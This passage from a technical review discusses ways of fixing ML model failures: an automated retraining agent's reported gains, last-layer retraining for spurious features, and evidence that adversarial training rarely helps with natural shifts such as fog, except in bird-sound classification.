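- 10–20% examples from the model's previous training set, to limit forgetting.

Each retraining starts from the original base model, so if a new version is worse, the system can go back to the previous dataset without undoing a series of updates. By default, the system accepts a new version only if it scores at least 96% on the known failures and gets no more than two previously correct examples wrong.

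In one trial, which used public test data in place of real customers' requests, a model sorted requests into 30 categories and got 84.9% of 2,999 right. Pioneer Agent found that many of the 453 errors came from a few confusions. For instance, the model put 39 of 40 misclassified questions about flight status into the "time" category, apparently because they began with "how long". Pioneer Agent then built a training set of 1,254 examples, and the retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right. One of the remaining three had a wrong label. When Pioneer Agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, accuracy on the 453 failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the earlier version. The run took an hour and cost about $3.50.

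The paper summarises this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The training data also included corrected failures, so the 99.3% partly measures how well the model memorised them. Training on half of the failures and testing on the other half would have shown how well the model handles new requests of the same kind.

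The check for new errors was also weak. After retraining, the model got one wrong out of 198 requests it had previously answered correctly (95% Wilson interval 0.1% to 2.8%). A model with a true error rate of 2% on such requests would still stay within the two-error limit about a quarter of the time.

In a separate set of tests, Atreja and colleagues used held-out data and simulated logs with a growing share of corrupted examples. For instance, they changed "bought" to "didn't buy" in one maths problem but left the answer unchanged. Pioneer Agent tried to exclude such examples. Over three batches of school maths problems, its model's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while the accuracy of a model retrained on all the examples fell from 71.6% to 64.7%.

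That comparison favours Pioneer Agent, because the other model also trained on some wrong answers and couldn't return to an earlier version. In a more controlled test with correct answers for every example, Pioneer Agent's model scored 72.2% on 572 held-out problems, compared with about 64% for training on everything and 71.2% for training only on clean problems. The one-point lead over clean data could be chance. The results more clearly support checking logged failures before training on them.

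### Cheaper repairs

Some failures don't require retraining. Pioneer Agent also worked on a model that marks names in text, which had produced 11,367 false alarms but only 1,890 misses. As part of the repair, it raised the confidence the model needed before marking a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. It also retrained the model and switched to a larger version, so it isn't clear how much the new threshold contributed. For a model that summarises conversations, a more specific instruction helped more than any change to the training settings.

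When a network relies on a spurious feature, retraining only its last layer may be enough. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer combines these into a score for each class c:

score(c) = w(c) · h(x) + b(c)

Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network as usual. They then keep the features but discard the last layer's weights w and b, and fit new ones on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. If some features respond to the bird and others to the background, the new weights can give the bird features more influence on the output.

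The balanced set should consist of examples that the network hasn't trained on, because reusing the training data gave worse results. Fitting the new layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with over a million images. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
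| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as Christians | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These worst-group results are about as good as those of a leading method that retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data, but average accuracy fell on every task. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, and blond men made up only 1% of the hair-colour data but a quarter of the balanced set. Developers who expect the same mix of groups in use as in the training data face the same choice as in the fog example. A less balanced set should reduce both the worst group's gain and the loss elsewhere.

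A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training images, a new last layer could still recognise the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When they matched in every image, it did much worse, because the original network could fit the training labels using the digit alone.

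The method also only partly corrected image classifiers' reliance on texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflicted, training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from medical data that the method can help the worst-performing groups but leaves networks susceptible to spurious features.

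Before retraining the whole network, the road-sign developers can fit a new last layer on the repair images and a sample of clear images that the classifier hasn't trained on, then run the same three tests. If the error in fog barely falls, the existing features probably don't hold enough information about foggy signs, and the earlier layers need retraining too.

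## How adversarial training affects accuracy on real images

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool with small pixel changes. The road-sign developers face errors caused by fog and snow, not tampering. Adversarial training can help them only if resistance to small changes carries over to natural shifts, and most experiments on still images have found that it doesn't.

### Accuracy under attack and its cost

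Researchers usually measure resistance to small changes with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as a failure if any attack finds a change within the size limit that makes the network misclassify it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared accuracy under AutoAttack with published results in 49 cases. In 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

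Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected AutoAttack results for 186 adversarially trained networks. These are the scores of the most robust network in each category:

| Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary network on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
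| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network usually scores close to 0% under attacks of this strength, so these are large gains. The newest of the 186 networks dates from 2024. High scores can also require a great deal of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them synthetic, to reach 73.7% under attack.

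The last two columns of the table overstate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs, and some were trained on far more data. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, and 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

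Adversarial training reduces accuracy on real images more as the perturbation budget grows. Moayeri and colleagues list clean ImageNet accuracy for several versions of ResNet-50. It was 75.8% after ordinary training, 73.7% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.5/255, 69.1% with 2/255 and 54.5% with 8/255.

Goodfellow's rule for weighing ordinary errors against errors under attack gives a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy. Bunzel's 30 ImageNet networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack. If ordinary networks of the same designs would have scored zero, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 8.5 points, it raises overall accuracy only when attackers supply more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of the inputs. The road-sign fleet receives almost no adversarially altered images.

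### Little transfer to natural shifts

Lower accuracy on clean photographs might be acceptable if the network did better in unfamiliar conditions. Taori and colleagues looked for such a benefit by testing their 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings, including seven natural shifts, 38 synthetic corruptions and several gradient attacks. Of the networks, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation.

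For each network, the researchers calculated effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under a shift in the data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Networks that withstood attacks unusually well did no better than expected on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, such as noise and blur, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24.

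Adversarial training may have had little to fix on ImageNetV2, which is a mild shift where networks lose accuracy mostly because the photographs are slightly harder. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the other natural shifts, including ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

They also found no single synthetic test that could consistently stand in for real photographs. Results on images with altered brightness or added blur predicted performance under some natural shifts better than most synthetic tests did, but networks trained on such images had little effective robustness to those shifts. A developer who picks a training method because it does well on a synthetic test may therefore see no improvement on real images.

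### Exceptions in video frames and drawings

Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness in two tests based on video. Each test scores a network on one frame and then on the frame it handles worst within ten frames in either direction. People can barely tell neighbouring frames apart, so this is the natural shift in the study that most resembles a small pixel change.

On average, the adversarially trained networks exceeded the worst-frame accuracy predicted from their single-frame accuracy by 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 points on the other. But their relative robustness, which compares them with the same network after ordinary training, was negative. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames of the first dataset and 0.7 points less on those of the second. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, but their accuracy was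 lower to begin with, so a developer would still do better with the ordinary network.

Results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal features, scored 22.7 points above the prediction. It was 5.7 points more accurate on these images than the same network without adversarial training or the denoising layers. One possible reason is that drawings and sculptures lack much of the fine texture of photographs, and small pixel changes disrupt texture easily. Adversarial training is therefore worth trying for a developer whose inputs include drawings, although this result comes from one network and the denoising layers may explain part of the gain.

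### Gains from more varied training data

Training on more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5 points above their predicted accuracy. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But another network trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

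Taori and colleagues trained networks on parts of ImageNet to find out why larger datasets help. They used between a half and one thirty-second of the images in one experiment, and 125, 250 or 500 of the classes in another. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't. This suggests that more photographs of the same kind aren't enough to improve effective robustness, although they might be in datasets larger than ImageNet.

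The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points. Some of that may come from the mismatched baseline that Shi and colleagues described.

### Why accuracy falls in fog

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy when conditions change the image in ways the attacks don't. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that it made networks less accurate on images with synthetic fog or altered contrast. Ford and colleagues had already seen a large drop in accuracy in the thickest fog they tested.

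Yin and colleagues explained this with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency patterns change sharply from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency ones change gradually across the picture. Fog reduces contrast over wide areas, so it mostly affects low frequencies. Adversarial training made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies and less robust to those at low ones. Training on images with random noise had the same side effect. This is plausibly because a network that learns to ignore fine detail has to rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

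The study suggests using a wider variety of altered images in training. AutoAugment, a set of image transformations tuned only for accuracy on clean images, gave the best results at the time on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

The road-sign classifier might lose less accuracy in real fog than these networks did in synthetic fog. But its developers want to reduce a 40% error rate in fog, and adversarial training is a poor first choice because it raised the error rate in the most similar experiment available.

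### How an attacker's budget can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues identified another way in which adversarial training can make a network less reliable on real images. They started with a model simple enough to analyse exactly, which predicts a number Y from a list of features X. Some features are core, which means that they determine Y, and the others are spurious. The data follow

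Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

where ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in θ*, and W is random noise. The features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. All the spurious features have a weight of zero in θ*, although they are correlated with the core ones.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the smallest average squared error, which are θ*. Adversarial training instead minimises

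L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

where E is the average over the data and p is the norm that limits the attack.

The attacker's best move is easy to work out. A change δ moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which can be at most ε · ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always choose the direction that makes the existing error larger, so the loss is

L(θ) = E[ ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε · ‖θ‖_q )² ]

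Without an attack, the error follows a normal distribution. Its variance is σ(θ)² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w², where σ_w² is the variance of the noise. The average absolute error is c · σ(θ), with c = √(2/π), or about 0.8. Expanding the square and substituting this gives

L(θ) = (1 − c²) · σ(θ)² + ( c · σ(θ) + ε · ‖θ‖_q )²

If ε is zero, the loss is σ(θ)², and the best weights are θ*. If ε is larger, the loss also depends on the size of the weights, ‖θ‖_q, so weights that predict slightly worse can have a lower loss if they are smaller.

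Suppose a core feature and a spurious one almost always have the same value in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make nearly the same predictions. The two choices differ in how far an attacker can move the prediction, here in multiples of ε:

| Norm that limits the attack | Norm of the weights that matters | All weight on the core feature | Weight split equally |
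|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the attacker has one perturbation budget for all the features. If the model uses both the core and the spurious feature, the attacker has to divide the budget between them and does less damage than it could to a model that uses only the core feature. Adversarial training therefore puts weight on the spurious feature even though that feature adds almost no information.

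Under ℓ∞, the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them doesn't make the model harder to attack. But a spurious feature that varies on a larger scale is harder to attack. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third gives the same prediction, and a change of ε moves that prediction only a third as far. ℓ∞ training then favours the spurious feature too.

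Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ adversarial training, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the perturbation budget. Under ℓ∞, it grew only when they scaled those features up. When they then disrupted the correlations between spurious and core features, as a distribution shift would, models that had used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

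The paper acknowledges two limits to this argument. The argument treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but they can be hard to separate in a photograph, for example when an object's colour is misleading. It also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data and does not cover what happens with a finite training set.

### Tests on twenty networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, training each architecture with five ℓ₂ budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets. They were most interested in the background as a spurious feature.

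One test used photographs whose backgrounds researchers had replaced with either a background from another picture of the same class or a random one. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses when the new background no longer matches the class. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ adversarially trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ ones had a larger gap than ordinary networks. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7%, and that of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget by 18.9%.

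Another test used Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. The accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger for all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for ordinary networks.

The researchers also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the drops in accuracy. As the ℓ₂ budget grew, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise elsewhere. ℓ∞ networks showed the same trend in a ten-class task, but not with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, a smaller change to a background is enough to make it indicate the wrong class. The spurious features would then be on a smaller scale, where the researchers' theory predicts no effect under ℓ∞.

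Their evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary ones did, and the researchers took this as a sign of reliance on spurious features. But less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller share anyway. In the earlier invented example of effective robustness, an ordinary network that fell from 90% to 84% kept 93% of its accuracy, while one that fell from 80% to 70% kept 88%. It would have been fairer to compare each adversarially trained network with ordinary ones of equal ImageNet accuracy. The same concern applies to the background gaps, but less to the noise test, because the researchers adjusted that test for each network's general sensitivity to noise.

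On ImageNet photographs corrupted with noise, blur or digital distortions, the two kinds of network kept about the same share of their accuracy. The comparison didn't include weather corruptions, so it doesn't contradict the fog result.

Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour correlated with class, then trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger this correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. Accuracy under attack is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has learned the right features. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which covers 21 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, states a similar conclusion in its title.

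### When ℓ∞ changes reduce reliance on spurious features

In some of the tests, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues' theory doesn't explain. The January 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues offers a possible reason. They replace adversarial training with a simpler two-stage procedure that trains one classifier on clean data, then a new classifier on data altered to fool the first.

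The data have one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and one spurious feature, which agrees with it in a share ζ of the training examples. Each feature has a separability

m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ is the feature's average for one class (the other class has −μ) and Σ is its covariance. A high m means that the classes are far apart compared with the spread within each, so the feature is easy to use. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

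The effect of ℓ∞ changes depended on ζ and on which feature was easier to use:

- If the spurious feature was easier to use and nearly always agreed with the label, the changes lowered accuracy on the balanced test.
- If the spurious feature agreed with the label only moderately often, small changes could raise accuracy over a wide range of separabilities.
- If the core feature was easier to use, the changes could raise accuracy even when the spurious feature nearly always agreed with the label.

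Separability matters because an ℓ∞ attack moves every feature by the same amount towards the wrong class, so less separable features lose a larger share of their separation. For example, if the class averages are at ±2 for one feature and ±1 for another, a change of 0.1 removes 5% of the first feature's separation and 10% of the second's. This favours a new classifier that relies more on the feature that already separated the classes better. An ℓ₂ attack instead concentrates on the features with the largest weights, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains under ℓ₂.

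They confirmed these patterns with ordinary adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. They also note that separability is hard to measure in real data. The road-sign developers can't calculate whether a sign's shape is "easier" than the junction behind it, so they would have to test the effect directly, for example by pasting signs onto unusual backgrounds.

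### What happens to robustness when the data shift

Someone who uses adversarial training for security needs it to keep working when the images change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 706 networks. It attacked images from datasets with natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption. Separately, it tested images from the original source with attacks that the networks hadn't trained against.

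Accuracy under attack fell sharply in both cases:

| Training | Average drop on shifted images | Average drop under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

The leading CIFAR-10 network, for example, correctly classified 70.7% of familiar images under attack, 44.4% of shifted images under attack, and 35.8% of images under unfamiliar attacks. Accuracy under attack on the usual test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a network resists attack when the images or the attacks change.

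Li and colleagues report that the most robust networks lose the most accuracy in percentage points. The top network in their CIFAR-10 ranking lost about 30 points on average over the two kinds of test, and the bottom one lost 18. But the top network started with higher accuracy under attack, and both lost a little over 40% of that starting accuracy, so better networks kept most of their lead.

For most shifts, accuracy under attack on shifted images rose linearly with accuracy under attack on familiar images. Extending these lines, Li and colleagues predict that a network with perfect accuracy under attack on familiar images would get only 66% of shifted images right under attack for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, and 43% for ImageNet. Gains were particularly small in fog, where a 10-point increase in accuracy under attack on clear ImageNet images came with an increase of only about one point.

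The 43% is projected from a trend line that extends far beyond the data, since the best ImageNet network in Bunzel's table scores 62% under attack. A new training method might not follow that trend, and Li and colleagues found some methods that beat the trend under unfamiliar attacks. The projection is still a good reason to doubt that further progress on the standard attack will be enough by itself.

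The study also included networks designed to handle corrupted images rather than attacks. One of them, CARD-Deck, classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack, compared with 76.0% for the leading adversarially trained network. Under attack, CARD-Deck got only 1% right even on unshifted images, so developers who need both kinds of robustness have to test for both. Combining the two approaches isn't straightforward. A method that trained against several attacks and added a technique for handling shifts did worse than standard adversarial training on shifted images under attack.

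### Large pretrained networks

Most of these results come from networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Developers now often start with a much larger network already trained on a huge collection of images, and such a network might behave differently.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their "attacks" were visible changes that left the object recognisable, such as coloured geometric masks, synthetic corruptions and the artistic depictions in ImageNet-R. They measured the share of each network's correctly classified images that it got wrong after the change.

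This failure rate fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images. The fitted line runs from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. A tenfold increase in network size came with a drop of 13.4 points, but bigger networks also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. Data quality also seemed to matter. The best network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and failed on 10.3% of the images. Two networks trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

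The same study retrained three ordinary ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with a faint geometric mask. The networks learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not of other colours. The masks changed the images far more than the usual perturbation budget allows, but the benefit was again mostly limited to changes like those in training. In a small test with six people, their accuracy stayed above 93% even with the heaviest masks.

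Pretraining also improves accuracy less on real-world datasets than on datasets with controlled shifts. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones.

None of this shows how adversarial training affects a large pretrained network's accuracy under natural shifts. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of defences for such networks, researchers mostly test against small pixel changes and pay too little attention to natural variation. The survey also warns that adversarial training can weaken a vision-language model's zero-shot ability to recognise classes from a written description, without further training. That would be a serious loss, because this ability is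 one of the main reasons to use such a model.

The results from smaller networks may therefore not apply in full. But large-scale pretraining has raised accuracy on natural shifts far more than adversarial training did in Taori and colleagues' tests. The road-sign developers would do better to start with a pretrained network and retrain it on their foggy images. If they also want to try adversarial training, they can train a second copy with small perturbations and keep it only if it is more accurate than the first on the held-out foggy images without losing too much accuracy on clear ones.

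## Adversarial training in driving, robotics and sound recognition

A network that steers a robot makes many decisions in a row, and each mistake changes what its sensors pick up next. Adversarial training with small input changes has mostly made such networks worse. It has worked better for networks that recognise birds by their calls. Driving systems have also improved when the adversarial examples change how other cars behave instead of changing pixels.

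### A robot that follows a person

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot controlled by two networks. One used camera images to detect hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. The other used a laser scan of 541 distances to select one of seven moves, so that the robot stayed about a metre from its operator.

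The researchers trained the gesture network with perturbation budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1 and 2 out of 255, then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with the operator in a surgical mask. Misread gestures switched the robot's mode twice after ordinary training, twice with a budget of 1 and 18 times with a budget of 2. People can't see a change of 2, so even training against invisible attacks led to more of these errors. The researchers retrained only the network's last few layers, which may have made the increase larger.

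For the laser network, they replaced small changes with a safety rule that the robot must never drive forward when something is within 20 cm. During training, they calculated an upper limit on the loss over all the scans the rule covered, so the finished network provably obeyed it. They tried three versions of the rule, each covering more scans than the last. The robot completed all seven scenarios without the rule, five with the mildest version, four with the next and none with the strictest.

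An altered scan could make the network trained without the rule drive towards a large object 10 cm away. But it was the only network that never failed in the seven scenarios, where no one altered the scans. With the two milder rules, the robot failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered. Lechner and colleagues also prove that average loss will be at least as high outside the covered region as inside it. Their proof assumes that the overall training loss stays above the limit enforced inside the region. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the robot's behaviour is better evidence than the proof.

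### Three tasks and 456 networks

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues checked whether newer techniques solve the problem. They tested 456 networks on gestures, laser navigation and driving. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training.

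The driving networks learned from a human driver's recordings to predict the curve of the road ahead. The researchers let them steer a car in a simulator built from real recordings, and tested each combination of network and budget, from 0 to 8, in 400 runs. Half the runs were in summer and winter conditions, as in the training data, and the rest were in autumn or at night, conditions absent from the training data. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

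Most of the ordinarily trained networks had no crashes in the 200 summer and winter runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on their crash rate. No network trained adversarially at the larger budgets could drive safely, even in these familiar conditions. None of the adversarially trained networks coped with autumn and night, and adversarial training made driving particularly worse in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

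The gesture results were more mixed. The researchers collected 459 new images that resembled the robot's real use, and separately measured accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Budget of 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
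| ViT-Small | Budget of 4 | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Budget of 1 | 89.9% | 35.3% |
| ViT-Large | Budget of 8, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, which, taken literally, doesn't fit these figures. ResNet-50 lost 25 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 75 under attack. By Goodfellow's rule, that would be worthwhile if attackers supplied more than about a quarter of the inputs, though the gain has no value for a robot that nobody attacks. Elsewhere in the paper, they make a claim that is easier to defend, that the newer techniques bring single-digit improvements, which are small compared with the harm adversarial training does.

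ViT-Large is an exception, because adversarial training seems to have improved it on both measures. The gains on new images are only 3 to 4 points, with standard deviations of about 3 points over five training runs, so they could be due to chance. Both smaller networks in the table were more accurate after ordinary training. Several other networks trained with a budget of 8 scored about 41%, the same as a network that always answers "idle". They had failed to learn the task, so better training settings might avoid some of the damage.

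Larger networks helped only slightly with laser navigation. With the mildest safety rule, the best one reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a network of the same size without the rule. The earlier experiments suggested that the robot needs at least 80%.

### Bird calls in the field

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found the opposite under a large natural shift. They trained on focal recordings, in which someone has usually captured one bird clearly. They tested on soundscapes from recorders left in the field, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. The seven test sets came from places such as the Amazon basin, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada, and each covered between 21 and 132 species.

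The researchers turned each five-second clip into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is over time. They compared an image network called ConvNeXt with AudioProtoPNet, which uses the same main network but classifies a clip by comparing it with learned examples of each species. Both have about 88 million parameters. Their training minimised

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f(x) is the network's answer for spectrogram x. The first part rewards correct answers on the real recording, and the second rewards giving the same answer after a change δ. A one-step attack chose δ within a budget of 0.1 standard deviations of the spectrogram values. The method also used AWP and added random noise to the weights while computing the attack. Ordinary training used the same data augmentation, including added background noise, but none of these adversarial components.

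The score, cmAP, measures how well a network ranks clips containing a species above clips without it, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1.

| Test set | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary training | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 0.68 | 0.68 |
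| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The average gain of 0.04 is a relative improvement of 10.5%. ConvNeXt improved from 0.38 to 0.41, though its score fell by 0.01 on the Hawaiian recordings. All these scores are for unaltered recordings, so relative robustness was positive on most of the test sets.

Gains on five of seven test sets, with similar results for both networks, are good evidence of a real benefit. But Heinrich and colleagues trained each version five times and tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the scores don't show how much results vary between runs. They also report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43, but with only seven test sets, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

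It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the altered spectrograms. The researchers tried another version in which the attack changes the network's internal embedding as much as possible. In a preliminary test with ConvNeXt, this version raised the score from 0.47 to about 0.54 at every budget from 0.001 to 0.2. The main version reached 0.56. Embedding attacks with a budget of 0.001 hardly affect even an ordinary network, so AWP or the added weight noise may have produced much of the embedding version's gain. Testing AWP and the weight noise without an attack would show how much they contributed.

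### What could explain the opposite results

No experiment has applied both recipes to the same task, so every explanation for the difference is partly conjecture.

The choice of budget probably matters. Heinrich and colleagues selected theirs using labelled field recordings from an eighth site, so they used a real-world test set to tune adversarial training. In the robot experiments, budgets of 1 were often harmless or nearly so, and larger ones caused most of the damage. The bird networks also gained little of the robustness that usually reduces accuracy. Against a ten-step attack with half their training budget, they scored under 0.01 on a scale where 1 means no loss of performance. Their training may have worked mainly as a mild form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

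The training objective is another plausible cause. The bird networks always trained on both the real recording and the altered one. The standard objective in the driving experiment used only altered images, so it did not directly reward accurate steering on clean ones.

Size and architecture may also matter, since ViT-Large was the network that seemed to benefit in the gesture test. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fitting n examples smoothly takes at least n·d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For the gesture images, that is about 360 million parameters, close to ViT-Large's size. But a bird spectrogram has about 160,000 values, so by the same rule 88 million parameters would cover only about 550 recordings. The training sets had up to 500 recordings per species, so size alone probably can't explain the bird result.

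The kind of shift could matter too. Field recordings add noise throughout the spectrogram, which might resemble small adversarial changes. Autumn and night change colour and light over large areas of an image, which is more like the synthetic fog in which adversarial training reduced accuracy. This explanation fits both results, but no one has tested it on these data.

Finally, errors have different consequences in the two tasks. The bird networks only had to rank clips, and one bad answer didn't affect the next clip. A driving network has to output an exact curve, and a small error moves the car to a position that may be unlike any in the human driver's recordings. This could explain why lost accuracy led to so many crashes, but not why the bird networks became more accurate.

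A direct test would be to train the driving networks with the bird study's training method and choose the perturbation budget using a few labelled autumn drives. If the road-sign developers try adversarial training, the bird study is a reason to also keep clean images in the training objective.

### Adversaries that change the traffic

This kind of adversarial training searches for dangerous movements by other vehicles, because real cars are more likely to meet an aggressive driver than an altered pixel. *AdvSim* (2021) retrained two self-driving systems on scenes generated to make them crash. On new scenes aimed at the same system, the collision rate fell from 31.6% to 14.3% for one and from 32.0% to 17.7% for the other. On scenes aimed at different systems, retraining prevented only 11% to 32% of collisions, so much of the benefit was specific to each system's weaknesses.

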